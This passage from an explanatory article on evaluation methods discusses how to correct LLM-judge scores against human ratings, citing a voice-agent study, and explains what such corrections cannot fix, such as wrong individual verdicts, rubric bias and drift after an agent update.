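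Sometimes a simple multiplier is enough to correct a judge's average score. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (Singh, Purwar and Srivastava, 2026) compared GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 with human annotators on 242 customer service conversations in retail and telecoms. In retail, on a metric of how often customers had to repeat or correct themselves, the human average was 44% to 48% of GPT-4.1's in all three set-ups of the agent. A multiplier calculated from one set-up would have brought GPT-4.1's average to within about 10% of the human average in the others.

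Other metrics were less stable. One was the share of the agent's clarification requests that were necessary. In retail, the human average on this metric was 95% of GPT-5's in one set-up and 193% in another, so using the first figure as a multiplier in the second set-up would have given about half the human score. Annotators can also disagree with each other. In one telecoms set-up, three annotators counted an average of 1.3, 4.9 and 2.0 turns for the agent to recover from an error, so the multiplier would depend mostly on which annotator the team used.

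Singh and colleagues conclude that a linear correction for each metric is reasonable in retail, but that telecoms may also need changes to the rubric. Their evidence is the correlation between human and judge averages across ten metrics, which was above 0.9 in retail and 0.30 to 0.59 in telecoms. The retail correlation depends heavily on one metric with much larger values than the rest, and the rank correlations were only 0.62 and 0.54. A more direct test of a linear correction is whether the ratio between a metric's human and judge averages stays the same across set-ups. Even a stable ratio wouldn't show that the judge is right about individual conversations, because the study compared only averages.

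### What a correction leaves unchanged

PPI and Rogan-Gladen correct the average but don't identify which verdicts are wrong. The judge passed 160 of the shop's labelled conversations, and 42 of those customers were dissatisfied. The team can expect a similar share of the judge's passes in the pool to be wrong, but it can't tell which ones, so it shouldn't use the corrected average to decide which customers need a follow-up call.

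Correcting the scores also doesn't change which answers the rubric rewards. The original headphones rubric scored Answer B above Answer A, and quantile matching wouldn't reverse that order. If software chooses between answers by score, or trains the agent on the scores, it will still favour replies like B. The corrected average may later show that satisfaction has fallen, but the team has to change the rubric to stop the decline.

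Mistakes in the labels also carry over into the estimate. In a tutoring conversation from *GAUGE*, the tutor answered 165 although its working implied 330, and the human rater scored the conversation 10 out of 10. A correction based on such ratings can estimate satisfaction accurately while counting wrong answers as successes, so the shop still needs its separate limit on false claims.

Finally, a correction measured on an old agent can be wrong for a new one. Suppose the shop releases a warmer version and the judge's pass rate rises from 82% to 88%. Subtracting the old 18-point gap gives 70% satisfaction, an apparent six-point rise from 64%. If new labels show that the gap has grown to 28 points, satisfaction has fallen four points to 60%. Until the team has labels for the new version, it should report the 88% as the judge's pass rate and make no claim about satisfaction.
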